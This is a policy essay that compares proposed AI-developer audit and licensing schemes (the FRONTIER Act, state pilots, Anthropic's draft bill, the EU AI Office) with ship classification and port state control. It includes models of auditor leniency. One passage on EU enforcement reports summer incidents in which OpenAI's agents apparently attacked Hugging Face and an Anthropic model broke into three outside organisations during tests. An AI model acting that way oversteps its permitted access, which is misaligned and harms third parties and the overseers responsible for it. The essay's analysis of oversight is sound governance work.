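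Suppose an IVO reports in January and finds serious weaknesses in the spring. The developer dismisses it in early June, a month before its next report is due, and hires another the same day. If the six-month period starts again, the new IVO would not have to report until December, 11 months after the January report. The dismissed IVO may tell the Attorney General if it thinks the developer broke the law, but a poor safeguard isn't necessarily a violation. The Under Secretary could order an assessment in July but would first have to learn why the IVO had left.

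The owner of an old tanker could leave a classification society just before a special survey in much the same way. Fixing this for AI might not require amending the bill, which lets the Under Secretary make any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. But a future Under Secretary could repeal such a rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

### Other designs and their progress

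None of the federal proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

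| Measure | Who approves the certifiers | What it means for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department approves IVOs; nobody approves annual auditors | Compulsory checks above the thresholds, with no liability shield | Before House committees |
| California SB 813 | State attorney general | Shield from tort liability for meeting a private body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
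| Connecticut pilot | State consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | A certificate helps in court but is not a full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Virginia study | Not decided | Not decided | State commission studying the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators register with the Commerce Department | Compulsory assessment of models and practices | Circulated to lawmakers, under revision |

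Of the three state measures AI Frontiers describes, SB 813, which Fathom backed, came closest to Ball's scheme. Connecticut's pilot is the most useful to watch because several IVOs could operate under the same law, and the state could see whether companies come to favour one. Its legal benefit is smaller than SB 813's, which should make an easy certificate less attractive.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in frontier safety auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. Developers could no longer gain by choosing among those states, but they would face only one licensing office. If that office were lax, no state could make up for it. Connecticut's pilot might survive if certification remains voluntary.

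Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026, and Reuters relayed that the company had been showing it to members of Congress (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

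Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill has no licensing, lets evaluators certify themselves, and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to sell the "least bothersome audits available" as cheaply as possible.

That criticism also applies to part of the FRONTIER Act. Its annual auditors need no licence either, and developers may choose and pay them on much the same terms. The main difference is that the largest developers would also need a licensed IVO. Critics of Anthropic's draft are right that it drops this second check, but neither bill would require a licensed auditor for a developer with $4 billion in revenue.

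There is a reasonable case for registration without licensing. Audits could start sooner, because nobody would have to wait for a new office to approve the first firm. A government in dispute with a developer also couldn't pressure it by withdrawing its evaluator's licence. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that has already been a target of the executive branch and wants to protect itself. These arguments support limiting how officials use a licence more strongly than they support having no standards at all, since a court could review a decision to revoke a licence.

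Anthropic has since defended the draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the company's policy ideas for a small number of congressional offices and said it did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing Congress what it wants. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, but it has not said it will add licences for evaluators.

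### When leniency pays

AI Frontiers' objection applies to all the licensed schemes. Developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers, so a certifier that insists on expensive changes may lose its client to one that doesn't. Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of any certifier that is too lenient. The example below, which uses invented figures, shows when each side is likely to be right.

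One developer can choose among three licensed certifiers that charge the same fee but require different numbers of fixes. Fixes reduce the chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage.

| Certifier | Cost of fixes | Yearly chance of accident | Expected damage | Developer's cost if it pays all damage | If it pays half | If a shield covers all damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $30m | 0.2% | $20m | **$50m** | $40m | $30m |
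| Moderate | $15m | 0.4% | $40m | $55m | **$35m** | $15m |
| Lenient | $0 | 1% | $100m | $100m | $50m | **$0** |

The cheapest choice in each case is in bold. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage chooses the strict certifier, which is also the best choice for everyone else. If it expects to pay only half, because victims may struggle to prove the cause or the developer may go bankrupt, the moderate certifier is cheapest. If it expects to pay less than a quarter, the lenient certifier is cheapest.

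The last column applies to a developer with a full liability shield. If any licensed certifier's approval earns the shield, the developer gains nothing from a strict certifier's extra safety. A partial benefit such as Connecticut's may have the same effect if it is large enough. In this example, a certificate that cut the developer's expected share of the damage from a half to a fifth would make the lenient certifier the cheapest. Ball's shield, which the certifier can revoke, covers only customers' misuse, so its effect would depend on how much of the risk comes from misuse.

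The certifier faces a different calculation. Suppose that it has *n* clients, each worth the same profit, and that one will leave unless it gets an easy assessment. A strict certifier loses that client and keeps *n* − 1. A lenient one keeps all *n*, unless the government discovers the leniency and revokes its licence, which happens with probability *q*. Leniency pays when

*n*(1 − *q*) > *n* − 1, or *q* < 1/*n*.

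With three clients, the certifier gains by being lenient unless the government has at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. With one client, it gains unless it is certain to be caught, because its licence is worth nothing if that client leaves. A classification society with 5,000 equally valuable ships would risk its business to keep one of them only if the chance of losing its authorisation were below 0.02 per cent.

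If the client would leave only with probability *p*, the condition becomes *q* < *p*/*n*. A government can discourage leniency by catching more of it or by making it harder or less useful for clients to leave. Clients also have less reason to leave if the other certifiers are equally strict, so the least strict licensed firm affects how all the others behave. The calculation assumes that only one client asks for an easy assessment. If they all do, having many clients offers less protection against leniency.

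The licensing reply is therefore incomplete. Waiting for an accident before revoking a licence is unlikely to deter a lenient certifier. Even its client has only about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in ten years, far below the one-in-three chance needed to deter a certifier with three clients. Revocation becomes a serious threat only if officials regularly repeat assessments and compare the results. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to do this but does not require it.

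Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only two IVOs have the staff to assess a frontier developer, revoking one's licence leaves its clients with only the other, which may not have room for them. Licensing more firms would make revocation easier, but it would also give developers more choice and leave each firm with fewer clients.

### How AI certifiers differ from classification societies

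The most important difference from ship classification is that AI certifiers would have few clients. Probably fewer than ten American companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, so three IVOs sharing them would have two or three clients each. An IVO could earn money elsewhere, but if it lost its licence after failing a frontier developer's safeguards, its other clients would probably notice. Classification societies had thousands of ships each, and their own rules and reputations still did not prevent class-hopping.

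But small numbers also make switching easier to notice. Few people noticed when one old tanker changed its society in 1998. If one of the best-known AI companies dismissed its IVO a month before a report, journalists and investors would ask why. A new IVO would also need time to vet its staff, agree on security arrangements and learn how the developer's systems work. Developers may therefore have the most influence when they first choose an IVO, when they can compare several proposed methods and no IVO has a record yet.

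Certifiers can also be lenient in ways that are hard to prove. If a surveyor passes a hull plate that is too thin, another surveyor can measure the plate. When an evaluator tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the result depends partly on how much time and skill the evaluator puts into getting the model to succeed. An evaluator that stops early may honestly report that it found no danger. Under the FRONTIER Act each IVO would propose its own methods, so the government would need to know whether a mild finding came from a safer developer or from weaker tests. It could learn more by having two IVOs assess the same developer than by comparing IVOs with different clients.

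Access is the other difference, although the FRONTIER Act would narrow this difference. An IVO could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and would have to disclose any material limits on what it saw. The annual auditor would have weaker protection against restrictions on how it works. A developer might also object that its secrets could leak from the IVO's computers, and a careful IVO would have to take that seriously. Even a good inspector can miss problems that are out of sight, such as the corrosion in the *Erika*'s ballast tanks.

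Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (*Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024) studied auditing in nine industries to work out who should examine advanced AI. They concluded that private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, and tests that need no access to a model's inner workings. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical tests that do need such access, because of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying developers' claims. They estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, as in nuclear safety. That would cost far more than a licensing office, but a developer could not replace a public examiner with a more lenient one.

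## How ports check foreign ships

Under port state control, a country can inspect foreign ships that enter its ports. The owner of a tanker bound for Rotterdam can choose its flag and classification society, but not the Dutch officers who may inspect it there.

### Why a port can inspect a foreign ship

On the high seas, a ship answers almost entirely to its flag state. A port is part of the coastal state's territory, so a ship that enters one comes under local law as well. Article 219 of UNCLOS also obliges a port state to stop a foreign ship from sailing, as far as practicable, if it finds that the ship breaks international rules on seaworthiness and threatens to pollute the sea.

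Governments had the power to check foreign ships long before they made much use of it. The 1929 version of SOLAS already provided for control of foreign ships in port, according to *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017).

Port officers mostly enforce international conventions rather than national rules. The *Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2010), the European agreement on these inspections, has each country apply the conventions that are in force and that it has joined. Its Asia-Pacific counterpart, the Tokyo MoU's *Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region*, also bars a port state from holding foreign ships to stricter standards than its own ships. These limits make it harder for a country to use inspections to protect its own shipping companies, but they also mean that port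 officers can do little about weaknesses in the conventions.

An owner might try to escape a convention by registering in a state that never joined it. The Paris agreement counters this by requiring that ships of such states receive "no more favourable treatment" than others. The flag state takes on no new duty, since a treaty doesn't bind states outside it, but the port state sets the same terms for every ship in its harbours. According to SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment*, inspectors expect these ships to comply in substance with the convention. The article quotes Dick Welsh, director of the Isle of Man's register, who calls the clause an "absolute building block" of safe shipping because flag states could otherwise circumvent conventions everywhere.

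The clause also protects states that join a convention. Without it, their ships would have to compete with ships from countries that had not ratified, as Lo Piccolo (2022) explains in *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, a help page from the Bahamas register. A state therefore gains much less by staying out, at least for ships that trade with countries that have joined.

### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to the Paris MoU

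In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. Eight countries around the North Sea signed a memorandum on ship inspections in The Hague that year, but after the spill the public wanted a much stronger agreement. *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, from the International Association of Ports and Harbors (IAPH), traces the broader agreement that followed to this outcry. Fourteen countries signed it in Paris in January 1982, and it took effect that July. It covered safety, pollution, and the crew's living and working conditions.

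The countries had good reason to act together, because if one port inspects more strictly than its neighbour, owners can send their ships to the neighbour and the strict port loses business. The memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Members therefore follow common procedures, share their results in one database and accept a yearly quota of inspections.

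The memorandum is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, so it doesn't legally bind its members. However, EU directives have made its provisions binding on EU members. The agreement has 27 members, including Canada, although the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight other regional agreements follow the same model, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

### From arrival to detention

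A shared European database gives each ship a risk profile before it arrives. The profile depends on the type of ship, whether it is more than 12 years old, and the inspection records of its flag, its recognised organisation and the company that manages it. It also depends on what inspectors have found aboard in the past 36 months. Risk factors add points, and a ship with five or more points counts as high risk. The profile determines when the ship is next due for inspection.

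| Risk profile | Ports may inspect again after | Ports must inspect again after |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

A high-risk ship that keeps calling at ports in the region can expect about two routine inspections a year, while a low-risk ship may be inspected once in three years. The longer interval is valuable in itself to an owner with a tight schedule.

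An initial inspection covers the certificates, the general condition of the ship and any defects officers reported last time. If the officers find clear grounds to suspect that the ship, its equipment or its crew is substandard, they carry out a more detailed inspection. An expanded inspection covers 14 areas of risk. According to the European Parliament's summary of recent changes to EU law, it applies to high-risk ships and to passenger ships, bulk carriers and most kinds of tanker over 12 years old. Of the 32,206 inspections in 2014 and 2015 that Graziano and colleagues studied, 31 per cent were initial, 54 per cent more detailed and 15 per cent expanded.

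The officers are not allowed to have a commercial interest in the ship or the port, or to work for a classification society. They record each departure from the rules as a deficiency. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the most common category of deficiency in 2025 was fire safety, and fire doors alone accounted for 3.1 per cent of all deficiencies.

The master receives a written report and may be able to put off minor repairs until a later port. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the authority must make sure the hazard is gone before the ship sails, and it can detain the ship until then. A ship that the port cannot repair may go to the nearest suitable yard. Officers do not detain a ship for accidental damage on the voyage if the master or owner reported it promptly and repairs are under way. Without that exception, masters would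 have a reason to hide damage.

The authority notifies the flag state and, where appropriate, the recognised organisation that issued the certificates. The owner pays for the inspection that led to the detention, and the ship cannot leave until the owner has paid or given a guarantee. An appeal doesn't lift the detention. An owner who claims the delay was unjustified has to prove it.

The Paris MoU then publishes each ship's result on its website, where charterers, insurers and rival owners can look it up. Classification societies kept their survey reports confidential, so a port inspection gives outsiders evidence that they could not get from a ship's class certificate.

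### Refusal of access

Repeated detentions can get a ship banned from the whole region. Under the rules in the 2010 text, a ship faces refusal after more than two detentions in 36 months if its flag is on the "black list", which covers the flags with the worst records, or in 24 months if its flag is on the "grey list" above it.

The first refusal lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A third lasts at least two years, and the authorities lift it only if the owner has found a white-listed flag, an acceptable classification society and a managing company with a good record. The ban becomes permanent if the owner doesn't meet these conditions or if the ship is detained again. The EU's revised directive keeps the limit of two detentions in 36 months for ships under flags on its low-performance list, and member states have until 6 July 2027 to write the directive into national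 law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024).

Ports refused access 19 times in 2025 and 15 times in 2024, compared with 21 to 34 times a year from 2016 to 2019. It is hard to tell from such small numbers whether the threat works, because an owner who expects a ban can scrap the ship, repair it or send it elsewhere before the third detention. The rule also depends on the flag, so an owner with two detentions could avoid a ban by moving the ship to a white-listed register, if one would accept it.

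### How a flag gets on the white list

A flag's place on the white, grey or black list depends on how often officers in the region detained its ships over three years. A simple percentage would be unfair to small fleets, because two unlucky detentions could ruin the record of a flag with only 30 inspections. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* gives a formula that allows for chance:

*u* = *N*·*p* ± 0.5 ± *z*·√(*N*·*p*·(1 − *p*))

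*N* is the number of inspections and *p* is the detention rate the Paris MoU uses as its benchmark, 7 per cent, so *N*·*p* is the number of detentions a flag would have at exactly that rate. The square root measures how far the count would typically stray from that number by chance, and *z* = 1.645 sets the margin at 95 per cent certainty. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed the limit given by the plus signs, on the white list if they fall below the limit given by the minus signs, and on the grey list if they fall in between.

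Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections and 338 detentions in 2023–2025. A detention rate of 7 per cent would have meant 401.2 detentions. The square root of 5,731 × 0.07 × 0.93 is 19.3, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 31.8. The upper limit is 401.2 + 0.5 + 31.8, or about 433, and the lower limit is 401.2 − 0.5 − 31.8, or about 369. Panama is on the white list because its 338 detentions are below the lower limit.

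The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts Cameroon on the black list for 2022–2024, with 43 detentions in 144 inspections. The limit for a fleet of that size was 16 detentions.

| Flag and period | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White below | Black above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 2022–2024 | 6,035 | 257 | 4.3% | 389 | 456 | White |
| Panama, 2022–2024 | 5,854 | 390 | 6.7% | 377 | 442 | Grey |
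| Panama, 2023–2025 | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Cameroon, 2022–2024 | 144 | 43 | 29.9% | 5 | 16 | Black |
| St Kitts and Nevis, 2023–2025 | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 17 | 35 | Black |
| Tunisia, 2023–2025 | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 0 | 5 | Grey |

Panama returned to the white list mostly because the list's three-year period moved forward. The 2023–2025 list drops 2022 and adds 2025, when officers in the Paris region detained about 50 fewer Panamanian ships than in 2022. China's detentions of Panamanian ships do not affect the list, because the formula uses only inspections in the Paris region.

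In the last two rows, Tunisia has a worse detention rate than St Kitts and Nevis but is on a better list, because the lists allow for chance and five detentions in 31 inspections could more easily be bad luck. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections in three years do not appear on any list, so a small register can take on bad ships for some time before its record counts against it.

To rank flags within a list, the Paris MoU repeats the calculation, raising or lowering the yardstick in steps of three percentage points. Each step changes a flag's excess factor by one point. Cameroon's 43 detentions would have exceeded the limit with a yardstick of 22 per cent but not with one of 25 per cent, which gives it a factor of 6.56. A factor of 4 or more counts as very high risk.

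A ship can count as low risk, and so qualify for the longest interval between inspections, only if its flag state is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. South Korea had nine detentions in 219 inspections in 2023–2025 and missed the white list by one detention. Until the next list, no South Korean-flagged ship can qualify for that interval, however well its owner maintains it.

Across all flags, officers detained ships in about 4.0 per cent of inspections in 2023–2025. The current method is lenient enough that a flag can do worse than this average and still be white, as Panama does. The method will change on 6 July 2027. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new approach for recognised organisations, which it says is consistent with the one for flags. High performers will need a detention rate below the overall average, and those with at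 least twice the average will be low performers. If flags follow the same rule, the 2023–2025 figures would put both Panama and Liberia in the middle group. Liberia, the world's largest register, had a rate of 4.4 per cent and would miss the top group by less than half a percentage point.

### What a bad flag costs the owner

An owner can weigh the savings from a cheap flag against the expected cost of detentions. The illustrative calculation below assumes that a detention costs $200,000 in lost earnings, port charges and urgent repairs, and uses the detention rates for 2022–2024.

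If officers inspect the ship three times a year under Cameroon's flag, twice in the Paris region and once elsewhere, and each inspection has a 29.9 per cent chance of detention, the expected cost is 3 × 0.299 × $200,000, or about $179,000 a year. If they inspect it once a year under Liberia's flag, with a 4.26 per cent chance of detention, the expected cost is 1 × 0.0426 × $200,000, or about $8,500 a year. Cameroon's flag would have to save the owner more than the difference, about $171,000 a year, to be worth choosing.

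Lower registration fees alone are unlikely to save that much. The owner would need larger savings, such as from postponing repairs, or would have to trade mostly where nobody inspects ships.

The calculation leaves out the risk of a ban. If the ship were inspected twice a year in the Paris region, with the same 30 per cent chance of detention each time, it would have about a one-in-four chance of at least three detentions within three years. With three inspections a year there, the chance would be slightly more than half.

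For a well-kept ship, however, the sum is badly misleading. A flag's detention rate is an average over the ships registered with it, and many owners choose a lax flag because their ships are already in poor condition. Registering a sound ship in Cameroon doesn't worsen its condition. It mainly leads inspectors to board the ship more often.

Suppose a detention costs $200,000, and a ship is inspected three times a year under a bad flag but once under a respectable one. If a well-kept ship has a 2 per cent chance of detention at each inspection under either flag, its expected yearly cost is $12,000 under the bad flag and $4,000 under the respectable one, a difference of only $8,000. For a worn ship with a 30 per cent chance, the costs are $180,000 and $60,000, a difference of $120,000. The worn ship would gain far more from a respectable flag, but a respectable register has good reason to refuse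 it, and the ship's own detentions would soon raise its risk profile.

The records of individual ships support this reading. Graziano and colleagues found that officers detained ships less than five years old in 0.9 per cent of inspections, compared with 8.5 per cent for ships over 30. When they allowed for the type of ship, the flag, the kind of inspection and the country, the gap narrowed from 7.6 percentage points to 4.7, so age still mattered a good deal even among ships with the same flag.

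Port state control therefore falls most heavily on bad ships under bad flags, as it should. It gives the owner of a good ship only a modest reason to avoid a bad flag. Banks, insurers and charterers probably give a stronger one.

### Evidence that inspections work

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 observations from Swedish records for 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat inspections of the same ships. Officers reported 63 per cent fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection.

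Owners probably fixed much of what the first inspectors found, since a ship with an uncorrected defect risks detention next time. But the study could not compare these ships with similar uninspected ones, because a ship that no officer has boarded has no list of defects. A ship with an unusually bad first result would tend to do better next time even without the inspection. Owners of the worst ships may also have stopped calling at Swedish ports, leaving the better ones in the sample. The 63 per cent is a before-and-after difference, and the part caused by inspections could be much smaller.

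Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, used 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2009 to study which defects recur. A ship with a structural deficiency at one inspection was 15.7 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, and the figure for fire and safety equipment was 16.9 points. Problems with management procedures showed no significant persistence. This makes sense if owners correct defects that are cheap to correct, such as a missing document, and put off work such as replacing steel, which can take weeks in a yard.

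A drop in deficiencies matters mainly if it leads to fewer accidents, which is harder to measure. Mejia and colleagues point out that accident records are poor, that accidents are hard to link to earlier inspections, and that nobody can identify the accidents an inspection prevented.

The largest attempt to measure whether inspections prevent accidents is Knapp's *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (2007), a doctoral thesis that combined data on 183,000 port inspections and 11,000 casualties, as the industry calls accidents to ships. Knapp found a measurable effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties, but not on that of serious or less serious ones. One possible explanation is that inspectors are good at finding the defects that sink ships, while smaller accidents are more often caused by crew mistakes.

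Knapp's work comes closest to a causal finding because part of it matched ships with similar ones to separate the effect of inspections from other characteristics. But matching can account only for recorded characteristics. Port officers choose ships they suspect, and if they pick one because of a neglected deck that no database mentions, it is already more dangerous than its match, which would make inspections look less useful than they are. A port could settle the question by inspecting some ships at random and following them for several years, but none of these studies had such data.

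Inspection records help to predict accidents. *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction* (2024) found that ships with more deficiencies in recent years had a higher predicted risk of later incidents. The flag was a less consistent guide, since a poor flag record raised the predicted risk for some ships and lowered it for others. These findings support using a ship's own history to decide whether to inspect it, though they don't show that inspections changed the risk. Knapp also concluded that the flag is only one useful signal among many.

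### Differences among ports and inspectors

The same ship can get a different result in a different port. Graziano and colleagues compared 25 European countries, which they did not name, and found that the share of inspections ending in detention ranged from zero in two countries to 11.8 per cent in another. Some countries may receive worse ships, but even after allowing for each ship's type, age and flag and the kind of inspection, the researchers found that detention was 6.1 percentage points more likely in one country than in the reference country, and 4.8 points less likely in another.

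These differences are large for ports that follow the same rules. They probably reflect differences in how officers work, although unrecorded differences in the ships could explain part of them. But differences between countries accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in whether an inspection found any deficiency, and the rest was among inspections within the same country.

Larger inspection teams detained a larger share of ships. Inspectors working alone detained 1.7 per cent, teams of two detained 4.3 per cent, and teams of three or more detained 13.8 per cent. The gaps widened slightly when the researchers allowed for the ships' characteristics. A larger team has time to look at more of the ship, but authorities may also send more people to a ship they already suspect, so adding an inspector might not raise the detention rate by as much. An inspector's training mattered far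 less. Engineers and naval architects were at most about one percentage point more likely than former deck officers to be part of an inspection that ended in detention.

Detention rates for the same flag also differ by region. Ships flying Sierra Leone's flag had 10 detentions in 172 inspections in the Paris region in 2023–2025, a rate of 5.8 per cent, and the flag is on the grey list. The Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* for the same years gives it 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections, or 13.6 per cent, and places it among the low performers. The register may have worse ships in Asia, or Asian ports may be stricter. Either way, an owner can choose a route where detention is less likely.

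### Why detentions are rising

In 2025, officers in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections of 14,554 ships. They found deficiencies in 60 per cent of the inspections and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18 per cent. The detention rate was 2.99 per cent in 2019 and has been above 3.8 per cent every year since 2022. The Paris MoU found no single area of non-compliance behind the rise, which it considers a possible sign of falling standards.

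The detention rate can rise even if ships are not getting worse, because inspectors may have become stricter or better at targeting risky ships. Since they choose ships by risk, the rate does not represent the world's fleet.

The size of the rise in detentions also depends on the starting year. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports a 2026 paper by Survitec, a supplier to the shipping industry, which found that detentions under the main inspection systems had risen by about 70 per cent in five years while the number of inspections stayed flat. In the Paris region, detentions rose by a similar 78 per cent from the first year of the pandemic, but by 28 per cent from 2019. The smaller rise is still substantial, given that officers carried out fewer inspections in 2025.

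Survitec also found that most detained ships had only one detention. If that is right, the rules on refusing access affect few detained ships, because a ban requires at least three detentions.

### What port inspections miss

A single officer carried out more than half of the European inspections in 2014 and 2015. Graziano and colleagues give the example of an officer with a deck background who spends 20 minutes on the bridge and the life-saving equipment, and another 20 on the engine room, the cargo spaces and the pollution records. No one could check the steel of a large tanker in that time. The ballast tanks may also be full in port, so the officer can't inspect them. They can also be full during oil companies' inspections, which missed the corrosion in the *Erika*.

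The officers therefore still depend on the certificates for much of what they cannot see, but a ship can have faults even when its certificates are in order. From September to November 2025, inspectors in the Paris region paid special attention to ballast water treatment systems. Paris MoU (2026) reported that the documents were mostly in order, but that the equipment often did not work properly or the crew did not know how to use it.

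Owners can also choose where their ships are inspected, which researchers call port-shopping. This weakens the system because the ship escapes a strict inspection, and the lenient one goes into the database that other ports use to judge its risk. Owners can alter a ship's risk profile by changing its flag or classification society too, and Cariou and Wolff found that ships in poor condition made both changes more often. But the ship's own detentions from the past 36 months still count, so a new flag does not immediately clear its record.

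Port officers cannot check a ship that sails past without calling, as many tankers in the shadow fleet do. Yearly quotas prevent member countries from ignoring altogether the ships that do call, but a country can meet its quota with quick inspections that find very little. In 2014 and 2015, officers in one European country reported at least one deficiency in 69 per cent of inspections, while officers in another did so in only 20 per cent.

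## How countries could check AI developers based elsewhere

A port officer in Rotterdam can detain a Liberian-flagged tanker without asking Liberia, because the owner chose to bring it there. Similarly, a government that controls entry to a market AI developers want can set the terms of entry, whatever their home countries require. It doesn't need a treaty, and it doesn't need to settle which country a company really belongs to. But the market has to be worth more to the developer than complying costs, and officials have to be able to tell whether the developer has complied.

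### How far European law reaches

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps the model's technical documents, answers the authorities' questions and must give up the job if the provider breaks the Act. This gives European officials someone within reach to question, which the French authorities lacked after the *Erika* sank. Providers that publish a model's weights under an open licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

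Systemic-risk models are generally the most capable ones. The European Commission explains that their providers must notify the Commission about these models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), has sole authority over general-purpose models. A developer therefore can't look for a lenient member state the way a shipowner can look for a lenient port within the Paris region. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly. Christoph describes the office's powers as a sequence of steps, and these powers match those of port state control quite closely.

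| Step | Port officers | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Check the papers | Read the ship's certificates | Demand documents and information (Article 91) |
| Look closer | Inspect in detail if they have clear grounds | Evaluate the model, with access to source code, if the documents fall short or the Act's scientific panel raises an alert (Article 92) |
| Require repairs | List deficiencies for the owner to correct | Order the provider to comply or reduce the risk (Article 93) |
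| Shut out | Detain the ship or refuse it access | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) |

A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. Stan notes that refusing an information request is itself an offence.

So far the office has used only the first step. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents foreign providers in the EU. It then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that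 the office found them insufficient. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph points out that it opened its first cases under the EU's law on large online platforms within months but issued no fines in the first year. Port officers work much faster because they can detain a ship the day it arrives, while an AI model stays on sale as officials read the developer's replies.

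The office is also short of people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of its evaluation unit in July. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), a law firm's briefing. Giving older tankers extra time would be a bad rule, but it does less harm in AI, where the newest models are usually the most dangerous.

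American companies have already changed some of their practices. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that Microsoft has changed its internal governance. These changes are easy to make, and nobody has yet seen the Act stop or alter a dangerous model.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

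The FRONTIER Act would give the United States a similar reach. It covers any developer above its computing threshold that is "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". This definition doesn't depend on where a developer is based, so it would seem to cover a French or Chinese developer with American customers. But a foreign developer that spends less than $1 billion on AI would avoid the audits and mainly have to publish reports and disclose critical incidents.

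The emergency powers in section 8 have no such floor. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

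The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

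A port's detention order is tougher on the owner. It lasts until the repairs are done, and the owner bears the burden of proof, whereas under section 8 the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The difference makes sense because an officer can point to a hole in the deck, while a finding about a model is partly a forecast of what somebody might do with it. The drawback is that officials would have to prove their case again every three months while the danger lasted.

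Enforcing an order abroad would be harder. The sponsor's summary doesn't mention an authorised representative, and a developer with no American staff, servers or bank account could ignore a fine. The US government would then have to work through the American companies that host the model, process the developer's payments or buy access to the model. The House hasn't voted on the bill, which will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January.

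### What a market is worth to a developer

All these powers depend on the developer wanting to stay. Take an illustrative developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, 20 per cent of it from one market, where compliance costs $50 million a year. Leaving would cost it $2 billion in sales, forty times the cost of complying. With compliance cost *C* and total revenue *R*, the developer breaks even when the market's share of revenue is

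*C* / *R* = $50 million / $10 billion = 0.5 per cent.

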